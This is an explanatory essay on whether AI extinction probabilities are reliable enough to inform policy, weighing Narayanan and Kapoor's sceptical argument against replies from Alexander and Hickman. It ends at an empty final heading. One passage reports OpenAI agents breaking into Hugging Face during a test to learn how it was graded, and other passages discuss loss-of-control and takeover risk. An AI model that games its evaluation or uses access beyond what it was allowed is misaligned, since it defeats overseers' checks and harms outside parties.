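# The case that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy

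## What AI extinction probabilities are and how they entered public debate

An AI extinction probability is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill every human. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and a few officials have given such estimates in public, often because an interviewer asked. The most quoted are between 10% and 25%. The informal name is "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", which seems to have started in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI.

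"Doom" covers several outcomes. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take it to typically mean human extinction within this century. Some people do mean that, as Scribner (2026) found in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, but others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The related term "existential risk" means a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes futures in which people survive but never again govern themselves. An AI catastrophe is a very large loss of life caused by AI, which may fall short of extinction. Studies set different thresholds for it; the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), uses the death of 10% of the world's population.

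People disagree about whether governments should consider these numbers at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in July 2024 that the estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Their critics reply that a rough number is still informative, or that the case for regulation does not depend on one.

### What "10% within a decade" asserts

Suppose a researcher says in September 2026 that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The claim specifies an outcome (nobody left alive), a cause (AI) and a deadline (September 2036). The time between a forecast and the date it refers to is the forecast's horizon, here ten years. People who quote these figures often leave out the horizon, even though it greatly affects what the figures mean. If the risk stayed constant, 10% per decade would be about 1% a year, and the total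 risk would reach about 54% by the end of the century, some 74 years later. So "10% by 2100" is a much lower estimate of the danger than "10% by 2036".

Some estimates are also conditional. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Someone who agreed with Irving, but thought superintelligence had only a 20% chance of arriving within the decade and expected any disaster to follow promptly, would estimate 10% for the decade (0.5 × 0.2).

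Estimates of the risk of dying in a road accident start from a count. In a typical recent year, about 40,000 people die on the roads of the United States, out of a population of roughly 340 million, or about 12 deaths for every 100,000 people. Statisticians use the term reference class for a set of past cases that they treat as similar enough to count together, and base rate for the frequency of the event within that class. Choosing the class takes some judgment. A teenager on a motorcycle and a pensioner who rarely drives are both US residents, but their risks are very different. An insurer who charged them the same premium would discover the mistake from the claims that come in every year.

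Nobody can make such a count for extinction by AI, because it has never happened. The two sides disagree about whether loosely similar past events could stand in for it. The researcher's 10% is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, whatever the expectation is based on. Someone who gives it expects extinction about as much as they would expect to draw the only black ball from a bag of ten.

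A subjective probability can rest on careful thought. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so other considerations must have lowered his estimate. Each input is itself a subjective probability, so the result is still a matter of judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, gave two estimates in June 2024, one above 50% based on his own reading of the evidence and one of 10% to 20% that allowed for the opinions of people who worry less.

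Subjective probabilities can still be checked by looking at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happens. A single event is not enough to judge a forecaster, because rain after a 10% forecast may mean that the forecaster was wrong or that this was the one day in ten. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert prediction for decades, made such checks possible by requiring a measurable outcome and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is human extinction.

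Insurers and economists use the term "tail risk" for very rare, very severe events, after the thin end of a probability distribution, where extreme outcomes lie. Whether AI extinction is a tail risk depends on whose estimate one uses. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability below 0.01% in April 2024, which would clearly make it one. Others put it at 10%, which is not rare, since it is only slightly less likely than getting three heads in a row from a fair coin.

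### How to score a forecast

Where outcomes do arrive, a scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a mark. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let *o* equal 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared distance between the two:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

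The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact occurred. With a minus sign in front, so that lower is again better, it is:

Logarithmic score = −[*o* ln *p* + (1 − *o*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The same 10% forecast scores −ln 0.9, about 0.105, if the event does not happen, and −ln 0.1, about 2.303, if it does. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of infinity.

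The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes 10% but says 30% to sound prudent, their expected Brier score, by their own estimate, is 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13, which is worse than the 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 they would expect from an honest report. Their expected logarithmic score is also worse, at about 0.44 compared with 0.33. If humans went extinct, however, nobody would be left to record the outcome as *o* = 1.

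### From no number to 25%

For more than a decade, p(doom) was a term used mostly by insiders. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and journalists began asking prominent researchers for their figures. Geoffrey Hinton at first declined to give one. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he laughed, said it was somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". He left Google that spring. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by the end of 2023 he had put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%, and that he raised the figure a year later.

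Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In May 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported his 10–20% estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. In an essay the previous week, Christiano had put the probability of takeover at about 20%, and the probability that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. These estimates ranged from 10% to 50% but were consistent, because they were for different outcomes.

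On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It was the best-known document on AI extinction that year, and it contained no probability. Hinton and Bengio signed it, together with more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. The signatories endorsed only a ranking of dangers, so a person could sign whether they privately put the risk at 1% or 50%, which presumably helped to gather so many names.

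Officials were also asked for their estimates. In 2023, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, put her p(doom) at about 15%. The figure has since circulated without a stated outcome or date.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked for his p(doom) on stage in Washington in September 2025. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios in *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not specify what would count as going badly, or by when. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute cited the remark as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is much more specific than what Axios reported. Hinton's 10% to 20% has also been attached to different outcomes. In a television interview covered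 by Fortune in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave it as the chance of AI taking control away from people, while other reports give it as his estimate for extinction.

The public figures differ in the outcome they cover (extinction, disempowerment or mass death) and in their time frame, which may be ten years, a century or unspecified. They are therefore not directly comparable, and an average of them would have no clear meaning.

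### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was narrower than that phrase. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, though not a sham. He said researchers inside the companies see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also held that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

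Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This was precise for a statement of its kind, with an outcome, a deadline and a lower bound, and he presented it as his personal view. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

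*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within about a day. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many commentators saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or a sales pitch. Other specialists backed the warning without adopting the number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers.

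According to Harford, Hinton suggested on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". His reason, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Business Insider, was that society has no experience of a technology that may soon be more intelligent than people. The article also reports that he dismissed a figure of only 1% as silly. These remarks are slightly in tension, since anyone who can rule out 1% must know something about the right answer. Perhaps Hinton meant that the evidence excludes very small numbers without singling out any larger one. Scribner quotes him telling CNN a month earlier that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

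Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that September that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research, and that it was not scientific just because a scientist had said it. Hinton replied in an October interview with the *Guardian*, summarised by 凤凰网, that he had not been making a prediction and had wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said that if someone tells you a car has a 10% chance of overturning, you do not get in.

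The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, including whether the probability has enough evidence behind it for a government to act on. Someone who puts a 10% risk on a car has usually seen crash records, or at least checked the brakes. Axios used aircraft to describe the same gap. Inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster before take-off. An aviation authority that received such a warning could demand the test data. Hubinger and Hinton have no record of earlier extinctions to hand over, and Hinton, at least, says openly that he is guessing.

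## The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then called AI Snake Oil. They start from the problem that by the time anyone has concrete evidence that AI can wipe out humanity, it may be too late to use it. But a government cannot prepare for everything that somebody fears, and few people want theirs to prepare for an alien invasion. People who worry about AI often offer a probability as the reason to take it more seriously than other feared dangers, and an estimate of 10% within a few decades would put AI near the top of any government's list. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody has an estimate good enough to rank AI's risk against others in this way.

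They do not number their steps. In its strongest form, the argument is:

1. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability only on inductive grounds (past cases), deductive grounds (a trusted model) or subjective grounds (the forecaster's own judgment).
3. AI extinction has no suitable reference class.
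4. Nobody has a model of AI extinction that deserves trust.
5. Judgment that rests on neither past cases nor a model is a guess, and no forecasting record can vouch for it.
6. The guesses are probably too high.
7. Therefore the estimates should not inform public policy.

Taken literally, the conclusion goes further than the premises. The argument starts from restrictions on freedom, but a government can respond to an estimate without restricting anyone, for example by paying for safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they write that forecasts need less justification when a policy's stakes are lower. The premises best support a narrower conclusion, that nobody should use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor most want to prevent.

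Some people might accept that the individual estimates are poor but still trust their average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Sceptics respond that the guesses run high, and averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction.

### Why a number needs reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor say a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Political philosophers call this public justification, and John Rawls's version is the best known. Rawls was mainly concerned with religious and moral doctrines. On his view, for example, a government may not ban pork on the grounds that the majority's faith forbids it. But he also thought that citizens arguing about basic political questions should rely on scientific conclusions only when they are uncontroversial, which is close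 to the premise Narayanan and Kapoor need.

The sceptics' example is a ban on open releases, in which a developer lets anyone download and run an AI model. Most of the harm from such a ban falls immediately on the companies and researchers who would have used the model, while the danger is speculative and in the future. An official who imposes the ban has to explain it to them. If the reason is a 10% chance of extinction, the official can only pass on whatever explanation the forecaster gave for the 10%.

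Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a number alone is not an explanation. If they announced an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, they say, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence. They think people forget to ask in the case of AI because most published probabilities come from some grounded method, so we have learned to trust a figure more than a verbal judgment. A tipster can give odds on the Kentucky Derby without reasons, they add, because people who dislike the odds can ignore them. A forecast used to justify a law does need reasons, because people cannot ignore the law.

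The alien example makes its point about bare numbers well. It is weaker as a comparison with AI, because several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people, and nothing comparable is true of aliens. Researchers who give high estimates also usually offer reasons, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But they cannot show why those reasons support 10% rather than 1%. The sceptical argument depends on this gap, so it is stronger against a particular figure than against the belief that there is a real danger.

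### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor say there are basically only three known ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. Car insurers use the inductive way, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on the data set, which is good enough for setting premiums. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the deductive way with a Sherlock Holmes story, *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, in which Holmes announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching the suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and he assumes that everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. He can therefore calculate the chance from a model of this thief that he relies on, without records of earlier jewel thieves.

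The remaining way is for forecasters to rely on judgment and ask others to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard this as an independent source of knowledge, because a good forecaster's hunch must still draw on past cases or on some picture of how the world works, even if the forecaster cannot spell it out. Forecasters who rely on judgment offer a track record in place of an explanation. To assess a subjective estimate of AI extinction, we therefore have to ask whether the forecaster had relevant cases or a picture of the world to draw on, and whether their record on other forecasts shows that they judged this one well.

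Narayanan and Kapoor reject the proposed reference classes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, because none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They also argue that AI has no model comparable to the one for asteroid impacts, where estimates rest largely on physics. Nor do they accept a forecaster's track record as enough, since success at calling elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing. They use a thought experiment to argue that ordinary scoring would hardly ever expose a forecaster who overstates the probability of very rare events.

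Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a reference class is never simply correct or incorrect, and that the uniqueness of AI extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind". This makes their argument easier to defend but less decisive. If support for a probability comes in degrees, their premises show that extinction estimates have much less support than insurance tables, but not that they have no support. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how much support an estimate needs before a government can use it.

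### Why the guesses might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for upward bias is mostly about who gives the estimates. A belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce it. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally think there is a serious chance of it going badly. In the smaller AI safety community, they add, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. They suspect a similar effect among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and gives extinction risks high priority. People who are already worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

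Such biases exist in many fields, but elsewhere events correct them. If election forecasters systematically favoured incumbents, a few elections would make it obvious. Forecasts of AI extinction don't get this correction, and people keep their initial opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

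All this is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure it, and selection can also work the other way. A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it. Coxon left the industry, and his remaining colleagues are presumably calmer on average than if everyone who felt as he did had stayed. The forecasters do not look especially alarmed either. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the AI experts, although Narayanan and Kapoor think even the lower figures may be vast overestimates.

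They give scoring as a further reason. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a mistaken 0% is unlimited, but a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses almost nothing. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the plausible range. They specify in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, while the median may be closer to what we intuitively call a person's true belief.

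The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks that risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 0.37%, nearly four times as high. A decision-maker should want the mean from this forecaster, because it is the overall probability that these beliefs imply. Similarly, if someone picks one of three bags at random, and the bags contain black balls in those proportions, the chance of drawing a black ball is 0.37%. The weakness of the mean is that it depends almost entirely on the largest of the three values, so a forecaster who includes one badly inflated possibility will report a badly inflated number.

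Later in 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan gave another reason to discount insiders, in an essay about whether AI progress was slowing. They argued that people at AI companies have an incentive to say things that suit their commercial interests, and a record of doing so. They were writing about predictions of AI's abilities, where the incentive clearly favours optimism. It is harder to say whether the incentive favours high or low estimates of extinction risk, because talk of doom can make a product sound powerful but also invites regulation and may frighten investors.

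### Probability and confidence

In their notes on further reading, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) to support the idea that a probability alone leaves out relevant information. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* separates the probability of a claim from analysts' confidence, meaning how far they believe they have a sound basis for the estimate. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have done a rigorous study and found that the race is even, or may know nothing about the race. Similarly, jurors in an American criminal trial should not convict someone without concrete evidence, even if guilt seems very likely.

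Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of available evidence:** how little the estimate depends on what the analyst believed before looking at the case.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely informed people could differ about the right figure.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate would be likely to change with further study, given the time and money available.

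One of their cases fits the sceptical argument almost perfectly. In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme. But Hayden could offer this judgment only with low confidence, because he could not find the rest of the programme. Bush, whose policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, declined to strike. He decided that a high probability based on thin evidence was not enough to justify force.

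Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction forecasts rest on weak evidence and that opinion about the risk varies widely. They do not discuss responsiveness to new information, which in Friedman and Zeckhauser's account also influenced the al-Kibar decision. The reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush could keep watching it. Barack Obama had less scope to wait in 2011, when the CIA thought it had found Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial, and the estimates Obama heard included 95% from the head of the bin Laden team and 60% from the agency's deputy director. Obama first asked for more information. By the spring there were no feasible ways left to gather it, and each further week gave the people in the compound another chance to notice the surveillance. He ordered the raid with weaker evidence and less agreement than Bush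 had about al-Kibar.

The comparison is awkward for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that little evidence can change anyone's mind about extinction. If they are right, a government gains nothing by postponing a decision until better estimates arrive. If useful evidence is coming, waiting may be worth the risk, but then the estimates might also become reliable enough to use.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also point out that the reliability of evidence makes no direct difference in classical decision theory. A government that maximises expected benefit treats a poorly supported 10% the same as a well supported 10%. Reliability matters for ethics and politics, because many people believe that a government should not cause harm without concrete justification. Their paper therefore supports the legitimacy premise much more than the idea that a poorly grounded probability is useless. Elsewhere they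 firmly favour numbers, arguing in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, on the bin Laden estimates, that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, rejects the widespread view that judgments of uncertainty in international politics are too subjective to be useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that officials can handle such figures. They mention that Lina Khan thought her 15% made her a techno-optimist, a label they would reserve for a figure about a thousand times smaller. Friedman and Zeckhauser ran a related experiment with 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Each read about three decisions, including a raid to free hostages. The researchers varied the probability that the hostages were in the building (60% or 75%) and, separately, each of the three parts of confidence.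 All three parts influenced how the officials judged the decisions, so they could evidently distinguish a probability from its basis. But the experiment did not involve very small probabilities, and the sceptics worry largely about people who cannot feel the difference between 1% and 0.01%.

### Where the argument stops

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of the practice. Their objection to these particular forecasts is empirical, and they accept that it could stop applying. They want each forecast to come with an account of its method and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough, but they are not asking forecasters to stop publishing.

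Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on ability tests or economic effects, because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a record. The difficulty is defining the milestones. In 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams, from which they thought policymakers could learn little.

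They confine the objection to public policy, writing that companies and other private decision-makers may find extinction forecasts helpful. That distinction is reasonable for a pension fund but odd for AI developers. Anthropic might legitimately use Hubinger's figure in deciding what to build, which affects everyone, but a government would have to set the same figure aside when supervising Anthropic.

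### Who has to prove what

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive. They also omit those reasons because people are using high estimates to argue for policies that restrict freedom, and they think the burden of evidence falls on those people. In their view, possible underestimates would need the same scrutiny only if someone used low estimates to argue for restrictions.

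This follows from the legitimacy premise only if leaving AI alone imposes nothing on anybody. Liberals have long accepted that the state may restrict one person to protect another. If AI could kill everyone, a company that builds it exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. Those people could demand a justification that reasonable people can accept, just as the users of open models could, and "the risk is negligible" is about as controversial as "the risk is 10%". Whether the state may leave them exposed depends on how large the danger is, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate.

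In other fields, the burden of proof often falls on whoever creates the risk. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show that it is acceptably safe. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, holds AI developers to a similar standard. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he thinks companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society accepts from nuclear reactors. That comparison itself relies on an estimate of AI risk. If the accepted risk were one in a hundred million, a system a million times too dangerous would carry a risk of 1%. Reversing the burden of proof would make developers responsible for producing a reliable estimate, but it wouldn't remove the need for one.

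That gives the sceptics a fair reply. If a forecaster cannot justify 10% because there are no past cases and no model, a developer cannot justify 0.001% either. Drug companies can run trials, but nobody can run a trial for extinction, so requiring developers to prove that their systems will not cause it might amount to a ban. Anyone could then stop any new technology by naming a catastrophe its makers could not rule out, which is the same problem as in the alien example. This is a good reason to demand some evidence before restricting people, but it rests on the harm done by false alarms. The legitimacy premise alone does not support it, because that premise protects the people at risk as well as the people under restriction.

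Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk". In a related objection, a reader asked in the comments how they can be confident of that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. They could answer that it is often easier to know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to know how large the risk is. Seat belts, for example, make a journey safer whether or not the road is dangerous. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still need evidence that restrictions raise the risk, and in July 2024 they left that argument for a later essay.

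### The sceptical case since 2024

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, states the argument more fully. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread and which people can keep under control. They offer this as a worldview and do not try to quantify probabilities. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Unlike the 2024 argument, the essay describes an alternative to the doom scenarios. But Narayanan and Kapoor present that future as the median outcome, and extinction would be an extreme one, so a reader could accept their account and still think there was a 5% chance of disaster.

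Kapoor and Narayanan returned to legitimacy in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They name three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it anticipates harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. This improves on the 2024 version, because they replace a yes-or-no test with a sliding scale and say outright that precaution is sometimes warranted. The point about responsibility suits misuse, where a criminal does the damage with a company's product, but not a loss of control, where the company's own system does the damage.

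In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, got access to the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they also see the incidents as support for their view that problems will emerge gradually, because the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

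The essay appeared within a week of Hubinger's post, and The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) noted that the essay did not respond directly to the 10% figure. Its authors write that they cannot yet be certain about cyberattacks by AI agents, but that there is enough evidence to warrant urgent action. They base this judgement on observed incidents and an identifiable mechanism, without a probability. Their standard of evidence therefore falls well short of proof, and a worried researcher could reasonably ask how many more incidents would be enough to meet that standard for a larger-scale loss of control.

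Their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), is more open to rapid change than the 2025 essay was. In it they announce a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on such automation. The group expects capabilities to keep improving quickly and hopes that measurement will give early warning.

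Other writers took up the argument in the autumn of 2026, after Hubinger's post. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, accepts that technical people can usefully put numbers on their own beliefs and revise them as they learn. But he argues that when a company's head of alignment science says "10%" in public, most people assume that an expert has calculated it. He would prefer researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the figure. However, it is hard to hold anyone to a warning that has no number or date. Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities because their verbal predictions were so vague that they could never be wrong.

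Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the forecaster's reputation has replaced a method, and that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, of which the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,600. Her own article also shows how easily these figures change when repeated. Hubinger gave his 10% for the next decade, but she reports it as a forecast for 2030.

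The science writer Philip Ball thinks the argument about numbers misses the point. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects to the industry's portrayal of people who build a technology as the only ones able to understand its dangers. He says reporters barely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. That is a good reason to question the claims harder, but it doesn't show whether they are mistaken, and some people who give high estimates, including Bengio, are academics.

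Harford asks what a forecast is for, since people also make predictions to start a conversation, get attention or build a reputation. Even a correct prediction can fail to help. In his example, planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they never thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow learned that the probability of AI extinction was exactly 10% would not know from that figure alone whether to worry about cyberattacks, engineered viruses or something else.

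## Two replies: rough probabilities still inform, and policy does not need reliable ones

Critics have answered Narayanan and Kapoor in two ways. Some argue that a rough probability conveys more than a vague word, so officials are better off hearing it. Others would give up the numbers and argue that a government should guard against a possible disaster even when nobody can say how likely it is. Many people hold both views, but the views face different objections. For example, if officials misread percentages, that is a reason not to give them percentages, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger.

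### What a percentage adds to a word

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely accept the defence of probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a team of experts who study whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and conclude, without any formal model, that it is very unlikely. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but Pluto would take extraordinary luck and Andromeda would take new physics. The team could keep inventing phrases for such differences, or it could use percentages. A space agency might sensibly fund a mission with a 25% chance of success and refuse one with a 5% chance, though both are "unlikely".

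Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, made the same point against the sceptics in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024). She cites a survey in which the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases of likelihood meant, and their answers differed widely. She also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor make their own estimates in words. She asks how much they think restricting AI would increase existential risk, since they write that it probably would, and what range of estimates they want policies to suit.

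Alexander answers the common complaint that a percentage claims more knowledge than the forecaster has by saying that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly distinguish probability from confidence. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a figure can ask. Alexander adds that the second digit of a superforecaster's estimate is informative, since events given a 23% chance happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. The studies behind that claim could only use questions whose answers had become known.

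Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials and reporters don't ask for the reasons behind an estimate. Alexander treats a famous person's estimate as a way to find those reasons. He compares quoting Bengio's 20% to quoting climatologists' belief in global warming, and says that anyone who wants the arguments should read them. The comparison is partly fair, but the climatologists' belief rests on measurements and on models that have made successful predictions, while Bengio's estimate rests on arguments, some of them good, that give no way to arrive at 20%.

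At the end of his post, Alexander agrees that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly than estimates about Mars or elections, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that if you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%, and that people who find this absurd must be relying on something they know, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

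The 50% depends on how one lists the possibilities. A person equally ignorant about three outcomes (extinction, survival under the control of AI, and survival in freedom) would give extinction one third. Alexander's argument doesn't need this step, though. People know some relevant things, and someone who has weighed them will lean towards one end of the scale or the other. Stating a rough probability does no harm, provided nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

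### How numbers record a change of mind

Narayanan and Kapoor object that rerunning the XPT might produce different figures. Hickman thinks this is a strength, because a series of estimates shows how opinion responds to events. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January, then to 70% overnight on 11 February. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

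The forecasters on that question had new evidence every week and an answer within three months. Estimates of AI extinction could drift up and down for decades without any event to show whether they were moving in the right direction. Hickman proposes scoring people on nearer questions. If someone is constantly surprised by the pace of AI progress, she argues, we should trust them less when they call the technology hype. This would at least penalise people who make checkable errors about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that skill at such questions carries over to extinction.

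### A cyberattack and two forecasters

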